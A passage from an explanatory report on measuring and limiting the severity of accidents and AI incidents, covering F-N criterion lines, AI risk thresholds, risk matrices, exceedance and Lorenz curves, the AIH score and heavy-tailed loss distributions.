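| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch line is 100 times as strict at 10 deaths and 10,000 times as strict at 1,000. The gap was smaller in practice because the Dutch line did not bind the authorities. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), calls it an orientation value, not a hard legal norm. Authorities had to justify a risk above the line, and TU Delft notes that they also had to justify one below it.

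The Netherlands has since stopped requiring the curve, so descriptions of the Dutch line as current practice are out of date. According to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, the new Environment and Planning Act no longer prescribes the calculation, although authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. The Act took effect on 1 January 2024 (Boeve and Groothuijse, *Kroniek van het omgevingsrecht*, 2024).

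The slope of a limit line expresses an attitude to large accidents. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which engineers call risk neutral. With a slope of −2, it must be 100 times rarer. This reflects the view that 1,000 deaths in one explosion are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes. Many people share that view, but a slope of −2 implies a very strong version of it. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* calculates the implied cost per death, starting from 7 million Swiss francs for an accident that kills one person. With a slope of −2, the cost per death rises to 700 million francs in an accident that kills 100 people, and to 7 billion in one that kills 1,000. The larger accident would then count as a total loss of 7 trillion francs, which few regulators who chose a slope of −2 can have intended.

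### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line, or goes furthest above it. Høj illustrates this with a line of slope −1 and C equal to 0.01. A system whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 10,000 years just touches the line, and its expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. A second system follows the line from 1 death to 1,000. By the sum given earlier, its expected toll is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 deaths a year. The test gives both systems the same result, though the second kills about 7.5 times as many people on average.

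The inconsistency appears when two systems are judged together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, take one system that kills 10 people once in 10 years and another that kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each has a limit of 1/n accidents per year with at least n deaths, and each is exactly at that limit. Together, they should be exactly at the combined limit of 2/n. But the pair has 0.11 accidents per year with at least 10 deaths, against a limit of 0.2. That ratio of 0.55 is the highest anywhere on the curve, so the pair appears to be just over halfway to its limit.

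If both accidents in the example became 50% more frequent, each system would fail its own test, but the pair would reach only 0.83 of the combined limit and pass. An operator with two intolerable plants could therefore get them approved by presenting them as one. An AI company could do the same if it could choose whether to report on its products separately or together.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, or average harm. Averages add up, so two systems each exactly at their limit stay exactly at the limit when combined. This rule can still treat large accidents as disproportionately bad if the analyst includes the extra harm in the measure of severity. Høj similarly recommends modelling the indirect consequences of a large accident explicitly instead of leaving them implicit in the slope of the limit line.

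HSE kept its criterion despite the objection. It conceded that the method was "not without its drawbacks" but found it helpful "in the absence of much else". HSE later moved partly towards the critics' position, telling inspectors to prefer expected deaths as the measure because research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents.

A better defence of criterion lines is that an average doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. TU Delft compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person with a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100 people. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. A Dutch advisory committee proposed adding three standard deviations to the expected toll, which makes the second system score about ten times as high as the first. However, the standard deviation of combined independent risks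 isn't the sum of their individual standard deviations, so this rule also gives inconsistent verdicts when systems are combined.

The objection matters most when the line is a strict pass-or-fail test. Drawing the line does little harm if the regulator also looks at the whole curve and the expected toll. But the regulator does need a fixed rule for what counts as one system. G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority included such a rule in his late-1970s proposal for British reactors, which Griesmeyer and Okrent describe. He set a limit for all reactors together, roughly equal to the risk of death from meteorites, and allotted one hundredth of it to each of an assumed 100 reactors.

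### Limits for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early case for limits of this kind on the most advanced AI systems. Their example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The amount of damage and the number of percentage points define one point on an exceedance graph, much like the British criterion. Unlike that criterion, the rule limits an increase in likelihood, so applying it requires an estimate of what would happen without the system.

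AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger stricter safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, and they warn that companies may be tempted to produce artificially low risk estimates to meet them. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

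In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose expected harm as the common measure for misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They then add the results and subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They estimate that cyberattacks would cause about $68 billion a year in additional harm if a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were openly sold to developers. They find too little evidence to give a figure for biological weapons.

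The $68 billion figure is illustrative. It scales with an estimate of global cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and most of the other inputs are the researchers' assumptions. It also leaves out any benefit from AI in defence.

Anterola and colleagues compare their result with the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. The law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total, most of which comes from many small attacks. On an exceedance curve, the legal threshold is a point on the severity axis, and the yearly total is the area under the curve. A total of $68 billion a year could come from 68 incidents of $1 billion each, or from 680,000 incidents of $100,000 each, all far below the legal threshold. A limit on expected harm therefore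 can't replace a limit on large incidents, because a company could meet either one while breaking the other.

The rule they propose for cyberattacks is a capability threshold after all. Stricter safeguards would apply once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed computing budget. To avoid acting on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, one success is enough to meet this requirement, however many attempts failed.

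### What past incidents show about a limit

Suppose a regulator sets a limit for the company with 100 incidents. The regulator tolerates ten losses a year of at least $100,000, and the limit line has a slope of −1.

| Loss of at least | Limit, per year | Observed, per year | 95% interval | Verdict on the past five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | 8 | 5.7 to 11 | Probably met, but not shown |
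| $1 million | 1 | 3 | 1.7 to 4.9 | Exceeded |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 to 2.3 | Exceeded |
| $100 million | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.005 to 1.1 | Unclear |

At $100 million the observed rate is 20 times the limit, but it is based on one incident, which is too few to establish whether the company exceeded the limit. A record can show a breach fairly quickly where incidents are common, but showing that a company meets a very low limit takes far longer. For example, the AEC's staff adopted an informal goal of one in 10 million for any single accident scenario, and Wellock points out that confirming such a figure would take generations of operating experience.

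Even a precise curve describes past incidents, and AI models change quickly enough that it may be a poor guide to the future risk a limit is meant to control. Anterola and colleagues report that no model before 2026 completed the simulated attack. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. An exceedance curve of cyber incidents up to 2025 contains no attacks by models with that ability, so a low curve for those years is poor evidence about later years.

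Missing incidents can also put a curve well below a limit that the real losses exceed. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses for 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as their central figure for worldwide losses. Part of the gap is due to differences in what the two figures cover, but Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure only as a lower bound.

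A curve can also be built by modelling future incidents instead of relying on past ones, as the reactor engineers did, but it can be even further from the truth. In a dispute over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed, General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000, Wellock reports. The error had partly to do with failures that share a cause, such as a manufacturing defect that disables every backup at once. A West German reactor had already had such a failure.

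Past incidents are most useful for checking a model's inputs. They can show how often people attempt a type of attack, how often it succeeds and what it costs. Anterola and colleagues expect these estimates to improve with the reports that the EU and California now require. Where the stakes are very high, a regulator can ask for more confidence that the risk is below the limit instead of lowering the limit. Griesmeyer and Okrent attribute this idea to the risk analyst Bowen, who argued that after a large accident it would be hard to tell whether society had been unlucky or had accepted an analysis that greatly underestimated the risk.

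## How do the other ways of showing severity compare?

Publications on AI incidents also use tables, bar charts and index numbers, and risk managers often use matrices. Most of these need less data than an exceedance curve, and some are easier to read. The invented record of 100 incidents in five years is a useful test of these methods because one loss of more than $100 million dominates it.

### Counts by level

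If the five loss bands are numbered as levels 1 to 5, they contain 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 incidents, respectively. A table of these counts requires no model and no assumption about the distance between levels. Readers can check it against the incident list, and if they also know the period covered and the band limits, they can use it to draw an exceedance curve.

Like a bare total count, though, it gives every incident the same weight, so readers can't tell how much of the total loss comes from the most severe incidents. The single Level 5 incident is 1% of the incidents but accounts for between 16% and 95% of the total loss, depending on where each loss fell within its band.

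A table of counts quickly shows when there is little to analyse. Abraham and colleagues concede that their weighted analysis of autonomous-vehicle incidents had "limited discriminatory power" because nearly all the incidents were at the two lowest levels, which a reader could have seen from the counts alone.

### Stacked bars by year

The MIT tracker's usual display is a bar for each year, divided into coloured segments. MIT lets users divide the bars by each incident's highest severity rating, among other things, and switch between numbers and proportions. The two views can give opposite impressions of the same data. Suppose the 100 incidents happened in this order:

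| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| Level 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All levels | 14 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 28 |
| Share at level 3 or above | 21% | 19% | 16% | 13% | 11% |

The company had three incidents at level 3 or above every year. Only the smallest incidents increased, perhaps because staff became better at reporting them. The company seems to be getting worse in the view by number, where the bars double in height, but better in the view by proportion, where the share of serious incidents halves.

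The same problem affects several of the trends that MIT highlights. For example, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but such failures didn't necessarily become rarer. Incidents involving image, voice and video generators have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up about half of the total, which would push down the share of almost everything else.

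MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also reports that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. But "negligible" includes incidents with no such content, so the trend could mean that more of the recorded incidents involve deepfakes, even if the typical deepfake is no worse than before.

MIT's chart partly remedies this by letting readers filter out incidents below a chosen severity. In the invented record, that leaves 3 incidents in each of the five years. Stacked bars show reasonably well how the mix of incidents changes, but they show the worst level poorly, because an incident that happens once in five years appears only as a thin strip in one of the five bars.

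### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with frequency on one axis and severity on the other. Each hazard goes into one cell, and the cell's colour or score sets the hazard's priority. Many organisations score each hazard on both axes and multiply the two scores.

We can put the invented record into a matrix by treating each level as a separate hazard. The frequency score is 1 for less than 0.1 incidents a year, 2 for 0.1 to 1, 3 for 1 to 10, and 4 for more than 10. The last column assumes that every loss was at the bottom of its band.

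| Level (severity score) | Incidents per year | Frequency score | Product | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 4 | $120,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | $500,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | $2 million |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | $8 million |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | $20 million |

The matrix ranks level 3 above level 4, although level 4 costs four times as much a year. Its scores also depend on how the company defines a hazard. If the 12 small incidents a year came equally from two products and the company listed the products separately, each would have 6 incidents a year and a score of 3 instead of 4. Both would look milder, and the matrix has no rule for combining them again.

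Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such errors come from the format itself. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller risk a higher one. Cox also argued that the categories should not be used to allocate a safety budget, and that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

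Cox finds that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning worse than ranking hazards at random, when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix splits probability and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.5. It rates a hazard "medium" if one of the two values is in the upper half and "low" if neither is. A hazard with probability 0.6 and severity 0.1 is rated medium, even though its expected harm (0.06) is lower than that of a hazard with 0.4 on both scales (0.16), which is rated low. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's argument for project managers, notes that this mix of frequent mild hazards and rare severe ones is quite common. The invented record has the same mix, since frequency falls at every step up in severity.

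Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, remedies some of these faults with logarithmic axes, which better separate hazards that differ by orders of magnitude. If each step on both axes is a tenfold increase, the scores behave like logarithms, so the analyst should add them instead of multiplying. The sums for the five levels are 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, so level 4 now ties with level 3 instead of ranking below it.

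*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) goes further by deriving the warning level from a probabilistic forecast of severity, so forecasters can later check how well their warnings did. This is an improvement, but an analyst who has such a forecast could also draw an exceedance curve from it.

Improving the axes of a risk matrix doesn't help when people disagree about the ratings that go into it. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that different assessors could rate the same hazard in public leisure activities very differently.

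The best argument for the matrix is speed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends it for a quick view of the most significant issues, including new safety concerns that incidents reveal. That seems reasonable for a developer who has just seen a new type of failure and has no data on it yet. Cox concluded, more mildly than the article's title suggests, that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. But for a record that already contains 100 measured losses, a matrix discards information for little benefit.

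### Per-severity exceedance curves

The cumulative exceedance curve shows how often incidents reach a given size, while a per-severity exceedance curve shows how many incidents to expect at one severity level. The per-severity curve's horizontal axis is a number of incidents, n, and its vertical axis is the probability of at least n incidents at that level in a given period.

Take level 4, with four incidents in five years, or 0.8 a year. Under a Poisson process the chance of none in a year is exp(−0.8), or 45%, so the chance of at least one is 55%. For at least two, the analyst must also subtract the chance of exactly one. If the year consists of many short slices, the incident could fall in any of them while the rest stay empty, and adding up those cases gives 0.8 × exp(−0.8), or 36%. In general, for a rate λ and a period t,

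P(at least two) = 1 − exp(−λt) × (1 + λt)

which is 19% here. The same method gives the other points.

| Incidents in a year | Level 3 (2 a year) | Level 4 (0.8 a year) | Level 5 (0.2 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 86% | 55% | 18% |
| At least 2 | 59% | 19% | 1.8% |
| At least 3 | 32% | 5% | 0.1% |

These percentages are imprecise because only four incidents are on record. The 95% interval for the level 4 rate runs from about 0.22 to 2.05 a year, so the chance of at least one in a year could be anywhere from 20% to 87%, and the chance of at least two from 2% to 61%. If incidents cluster, years with many of them would also be more common than the table shows.

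This curve is the right one for readers who have to plan for the number of incidents. For example, a company whose investigators can handle only one level 4 incident a year needs to know that there is a 19% chance of a second. The curve is also useful to an insurer that covers only the first two claims, or a regulator deciding how many inspectors to hire.

A reader who is worried about the size of losses needs the cumulative curve. If a finance director asks how likely a loss of $10 million or more is, the 55% figure is too low because it leaves out level 5. Incidents of $10 million or more happen at a rate of 1 a year, so the chance of at least one in a year is 63%. The difference is modest in this record, but the omitted incidents are always the most severe.

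One clear advantage of the per-severity curve for AI incidents is that it works with ordinal ratings. It counts only the incidents at one severity level, so nobody has to put a dollar value on "severe".

### Lorenz curves and the Gini index

Economists use the Lorenz curve to show how unequally income is distributed, and it can show the same for losses. The analyst sorts the incidents from smallest to largest loss and plots the cumulative share of the total loss against the cumulative share of incidents. If every loss were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The more the total depends on a few incidents, the further the curve falls below the diagonal.

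If each loss is counted at the bottom of its band, the 85 smallest incidents in the invented record account for 2% of the total loss, the worst five for 91%, and the worst one alone for 65%. Statements like these are easy to understand, and they show how concentrated the losses are, which the table of counts does not.

The Gini index reduces the curve to one number:

G = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve)

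The Gini index is 0 when all losses are equal and approaches 1 when a single incident accounts for all the losses. It is 0.95 for the invented record.

But the Gini index measures only inequality. If every loss were a thousand times smaller, the index would still be 0.95. If the company began to log harmless errors and added 100 incidents with no loss, the index would rise to about 0.975, although the harm had not changed. A report should therefore give the total loss alongside the Gini index.

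### The AIH score

The Lorenz curve requires amounts that can be added, so it can't be used with ordinal ratings. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a substitute called AIH. Its curve keeps the cumulative share of incidents on the horizontal axis, but the vertical axis shows the rank of the severity level instead of the share of the loss. On a scale with m levels, the curve reaches a height of k/m once it has covered all incidents up to level k. AIH is the area under this curve, and it is higher when more incidents have high ratings.

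The area is simple to work out. The incidents at level k form a strip as wide as their share of the total, and across that strip the curve rises from (k − 1)/m to k/m. The average height is (k − ½)/m. Adding up the strips gives

AIH = (mean level − ½) / m

So AIH is the mean level in another form, and it has the same defect as any other mean of ordinal ratings, because it treats the levels as equally spaced. Moving an incident from level 1 to level 2 raises AIH by exactly as much as moving one from level 4 to level 5. This contradicts Vei and colleagues' claim that the score depends only on the order of the levels and assumes nothing about the distances between them. They come close to acknowledging this when they describe AIH as a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, an older measure based on average rank.

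In the invented record, the mean level is 1.61 and AIH is 0.222. If the $100 million incident had been a level 1 incident instead, AIH would be 0.214, so the incident that probably matters most has little effect on the score.

What AIH measures also depends on what the analyst ranks. Vei and colleagues first applied it to 816 annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, made in March and April 2024. They ranked the groups of people harmed, such as users, workers and vulnerable groups, rather than the incidents themselves. Political and physical harms scored highest. Giudici and colleagues later applied AIH to severity ratings from the MIT tracker, where direct physical harm came only seventh of ten and harm to democracy sixth.

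### The joint index for 1,498 incidents

The MIT data that Giudici and colleagues used contain 30 ratings per incident, three for each of ten kinds of harm. The three ratings cover direct harm, indirect harm, and harm inferred from the description of the incident. The 1,498 incidents have 44,940 ratings in total.

The AIH scores for direct harm alone fall in a narrow range. The export uses six ratings, from 0 to 5, so a category whose incidents were all rated 1 would score 0.25. Direct financial harm, with 1,166 incidents at level 1 and 10 at level 5, scores 0.3063, or a mean rating of about 1.3 by the formula above. Malicious content scores highest, at 0.3588, or a mean rating of about 1.65.

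Giudici and colleagues combine the three ratings using the Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve to several dimensions. For each kind of harm, they make a table with a row for each severity level from 1 to 5, a column for each type of rating, and the number of incidents in each cell. For every possible selection of rows, they plot the selection's share of the rows against its share of each column's total. The zonoid is the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. With a single column, it is the area between the Lorenz curve and its mirror image.

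They then calculate two indices of concentration. The simpler one, the relative distance-Gini, takes every pair of rows, measures how far apart their numbers are, and averages the results. It gives a very different ranking from AIH.

| Kind of harm | Direct AIH | Rank of 10 | Joint index | Rank of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1 | 0.3592 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 2 | 0.3701 | 9 |
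| Financial | 0.3063 | 4 | 0.3909 | 6 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 7 | 0.4377 | 4 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 10 | 0.4612 | 1 |

Environmental harm ranks first on the joint index, although MIT reports that only one incident in its tracker has a direct environmental rating above negligible. This is because the index measures how unevenly incidents fall across the severity levels, regardless of which levels are worse. If all the incidents were at one level in all three columns, the index would be 0.462 whether that level was negligible or catastrophic. Environmental harm scores 0.4612 because almost all its ratings are negligible.

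With one type of rating, the index is the ordinary Gini index of the five counts. For the invented record, with counts of 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1, it equals 0.556. Reversing the counts, so that one incident is at level 1 and 60 are at level 5, would make the record far worse but leave the index at 0.556. A record with 20 incidents at every level, including 20 losses of more than $100 million, would score 0.

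In the MIT data, the distance index ranks the ten kinds of harm in the reverse order of direct AIH, except that financial harm and differential treatment swap places. The second index, based on the volume of the zonoid, reverses the order exactly. When most ratings are negligible, each incident with a higher rating raises AIH but also spreads the incidents more evenly across severity levels, which lowers the joint index.

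Giudici and colleagues caution that higher values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity", or that a harm is more common or affects more people. They advise also using AIH and other information when setting priorities. But they suggest in the abstract that the concentration patterns may help identify harms that deserve closer examination. It is hard to see how, since the harms at the top of the list are the ones with the fewest incidents above negligible.

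### How well people read these displays

Exceedance curves usually have logarithmic axes, which many trained readers misunderstand. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and randomly showed them graphs with either ordinary or logarithmic axes. They received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. On the overall measure, 93% read the ordinary graphs correctly, against 56% for graphs with two logarithmic axes. On one question the gap was wider, at 86% against 9%.

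The cumulative form itself seems to be less of an obstacle. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), 408 people decided when to leave for a bus, and their pay depended on their choices. One display showed the probability that the bus would arrive at or after each time, which is an exceedance curve with minutes in place of dollars. By the end, people who used it made decisions worth around 95% of the best possible payoff. They did nearly as well as people who used the best display, which showed the forecast as 50 dots, and better than people who used text.

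However, those participants made up to 40 decisions and saw the result of each one, which is practice that readers of an annual incident report don't get. The bus graphs also had ordinary axes. The study supports the view that people can learn to use a cumulative curve, but it doesn't show that they will understand an unfamiliar one with logarithmic axes.

Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, tested nine displays on well-educated people with little technical training. They found that a cumulative curve shown alone could badly mislead some participants about the mean. Printing the mean and the total loss beside the curve is an easy precaution.

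The best evidence on matrices comes from two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) presented fictional flood risks to participants in either a matrix or a short text. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 comparison questions correctly. Those who read the text averaged 7.2, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better than those who read the text, averaging 7.75.

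The labels on the axes mattered much more. In the second experiment, each category was five times as large as the previous category. Participants who saw the categories labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 7.6 correct answers, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4. The second group's advantage remained after the researchers removed the questions whose answers could be read off its labels. That group still got more than two fifths of the questions wrong.

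Colour can also distort decisions. According to a leaflet by the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind those experiments, people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this preference. The group advises against using colour when the aim is to inform.

None of these experiments used AI incidents, but the result on labels probably applies to them too. If a report numbers its levels from 1 to 5, readers may think that level 4 is twice as bad as level 2. In the invented record it is a hundred times as bad, so the axis should show the dollar limits of each level. If a scale has no such limits, words are safer labels than numbers.

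| Format | Data needed | Question it answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts by level | A level for each incident | How many incidents were at each level? | The worst incident counts the same as any other |
| Stacked bars by year | A level and a date for each incident | How is the mix of incidents changing? | Shares move when the reporting of small incidents changes |
| Risk matrix | A rough frequency and severity for each hazard | What should be looked at first? | It can rank a smaller risk above a larger one |
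| Cumulative exceedance curve | Severities in a unit, and the period | How often do losses reach a given size? | Many readers misread logarithmic axes |
| Per-severity exceedance curve | A level for each incident, the period and a model of arrivals | How likely are several incidents of this level? | It leaves out all the worse levels |
| Lorenz curve and Gini index | The size of each loss | How much of the harm comes from the worst few incidents? | Large and small totals can give the same result |
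| AIH | A level for each incident | How high is the average level? | It treats all steps between levels as equal |
| Joint concentration index | Several ratings for each incident | How unevenly do incidents fall across levels? | Mostly trivial and mostly catastrophic records can score the same |

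## How does the tail change what the curve means?

The worst loss in the invented record accounts for 1% of the company's incidents and, if every loss is valued at the bottom of its band, 65% of all the money lost. The tail of the distribution determines whether that was highly unusual or roughly what the company should expect, and how likely a loss larger than any on record is.

### Thin, lognormal and power-law tails

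In a thin tail, very large losses soon become practically impossible. The usual example is the exponential distribution, where each additional $10 million divides the probability of reaching a loss by the same factor. In a power-law tail, the probability falls by the same factor for each tenfold rise, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. If m is the smallest loss in the tail, then

P(S ≥ s) = (s/m)^(−α)

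A Pareto distribution is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The tail exponent α is the steepness of the line, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed. Its curve bends gently downwards on logarithmic axes, but a short stretch can look straight.

The table shows all three fitted to the invented record, each chosen to match it at $100,000 and at $10 million.

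| Loss of at least | Record | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law, α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| $1 million | 15% | 33% | 17% | 14% |
| $10 million | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $100 million | 1% | 0.00000003% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| $1 billion | none | practically 0 | 0.12% | 0.63% |
| $10 billion | none | practically 0 | 0.0095% | 0.22% |

The exponential is clearly wrong. At 20 incidents a year, it implies a $100 million loss about once in 160 million years, but the company had one within five years. The lognormal and the power law both fit the record well, so the record can't show which is right, but they imply different rates for losses larger than any in it. A loss of $1 billion or more would happen about once in 42 years under the lognormal and once in 8 under the power law. For $10 billion or more, the figures are about once in 530 years and once in 23.

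### Three consequences of the slope

In a power-law tail, each tenfold severity band has 10^(−α) times as many incidents as the band below, and each incident does ten times as much harm. The band therefore contributes 10^(1−α) times as much total harm, which is 3.2 times as much when α = 0.5 and about a third as much when α = 1.5. When the slope is −1 (α = 1), every band contributes equally. On a shallower curve, most of the harm comes from the largest incidents.

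The mean is the sum of the contributions from all the bands. If α is above 1, each band contributes a fixed fraction of what the previous band does, and the sum converges to αm/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the contributions never shrink and the mean is infinite. Every recorded loss is still finite, but the average never settles as the record grows. The variance depends on squared losses, so the ratio between successive bands becomes 10^(2−α), and the variance is infinite unless α is above 2.

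The share held by the worst incidents follows from the same formula. The worst fraction p of incidents begins at a loss of m × p^(−1/α). Their average is α/(α − 1) times that starting point, just as the average of all incidents is α/(α − 1) times m. The worst incidents are therefore p^(−1/α) times as costly as the average one, and their share of the total is

p × p^(−1/α) = p^(1−1/α)

When α is between 1 and 2, the error in an average also shrinks more slowly than usual as the number of incidents, n, grows: in proportion to n^(−(1−1/α)) instead of n^(−1/2).

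| α | Loss in each band, relative to the band below | Share of the total held by the worst 1% | Data needed to halve the error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | No fixed share | No finite mean to estimate |
| 1 | 1 | No fixed share | No finite mean to estimate |
| 1.1 | 0.79 | 66% | About 2,000 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 22% | 8 times as much |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10% | About 4 times as much |

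For comparison, the worst 1% of exponential losses hold about 6% of the total. The other shares are for a pure Pareto distribution. A short record with α = 1.1 will usually show a share smaller than 66%, because it usually misses the rarest, largest losses.

In the invented record, the slopes of the four steps are −0.40, −0.43, −0.48 and −0.70. They average about −0.5, and all are shallower than −1. If just one of the four incidents in the second-highest band had cost $100 million instead, the last slope would have been −0.40, the same as the first.

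### Averages, trends and "no catastrophe so far"

The average loss in the record is $1.5 million, or $0.5 million without the worst incident. Collecting more data won't make the average settle if α really is 0.5, because the largest of n losses then typically grows in proportion to n². The total does too, so the average grows in proportion to n. A company that kept records for ten years instead of five would typically find that its average loss had doubled, even if its risks had stayed the same.

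Comparisons between years are even less reliable. If each loss is counted at the bottom of its band, the company lost about $12.6 million in each of the first three years, $102.7 million in the fourth and $12.7 million in the fifth. A manager could report an eightfold increase followed by an 88% improvement, even though the company had three incidents of $1 million or more every year.

Electricity companies have the same difficulty with real data. The standard measure of reliability is the minutes per year that the average customer spends without power. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) shows that this measure jumps erratically from year to year when it includes major storms, although equipment and repair procedures change slowly. The industry has traditionally left out the worst days. This gives a stable trend for routine faults,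 but it can't show whether a company is getting better at handling storms.

The absence of incidents at the highest severities is also weak evidence. The power law in the first table gives a 54% chance of five years without a billion-dollar loss, and the lognormal gives 89%, so the company's experience would not be surprising under either.

If the distribution stays the same, the next 100 incidents are as likely as the last 100 to include the largest of all 200. The company therefore has an even chance of breaking its record in the next five years or so, whatever the tail looks like, but the tail determines how far the new record is likely to exceed the old one. In a power law, the first loss to break the record has a 10^(−α) chance of being at least ten times the old one, which is 32% for α = 0.5 and 1% for α = 2.

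### Estimating the exponent

Few distributions follow a power law over their whole range, so an analyst first has to choose a threshold, u, where the tail begins. Setting it too low includes ordinary incidents that follow some other pattern, and setting it too high leaves too few incidents to analyse. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) recommends trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the smallest maximum gap between the fitted curve and the data. In a deliberately difficult test, the method needed about 1,000 observations above the threshold to work well, far more than most collections of serious incidents contain.

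The exponent itself is easy to calculate. If losses above u follow a Pareto distribution, then ln(S/u) follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. The analyst averages the logarithms and inverts the result. For n losses s₁ to sₙ at or above u,

α ≈ n / [ln(s₁/u) + ln(s₂/u) + … + ln(sₙ/u)]

This is the Hill estimator, the value of α that makes the observed losses most probable. Its standard error is about α/√n. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations as a rule of thumb. Their paper uses α for the slope of the probability density, which is steeper by 1 than the exceedance curve, so subtracting 1 from its exponents gives the α used here.

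Many analysts instead estimate the exponent by fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, but this estimate can be badly wrong. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law whose exponent, in the convention used here, was 1.5. The Hill estimator gave 1.50, while two line fits gave 0.39 and 0.19, with error estimates too small to reveal the problem.

The invented record has loss bands instead of exact losses, but a version of the same method still works. Let N be the number of incidents at or above the threshold. Score each incident 0 if it is in the first band above the threshold, 1 if it is in the next, and so on, and let K be the sum of the scores. For tenfold bands,

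α ≈ log₁₀(1 + N/K)

| Threshold | N | K | Estimated α | Standard error, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 61 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| $100,000 | 40 | 21 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| $1 million | 15 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| $10 million | 5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The estimate of α rises with the threshold, as it would if the true curve bent downwards like a lognormal, but the rise could also be chance. At a threshold of $10 million, the error is too large to tell whether α is above or below 1, and the part of the curve above that threshold matters most for the mean.

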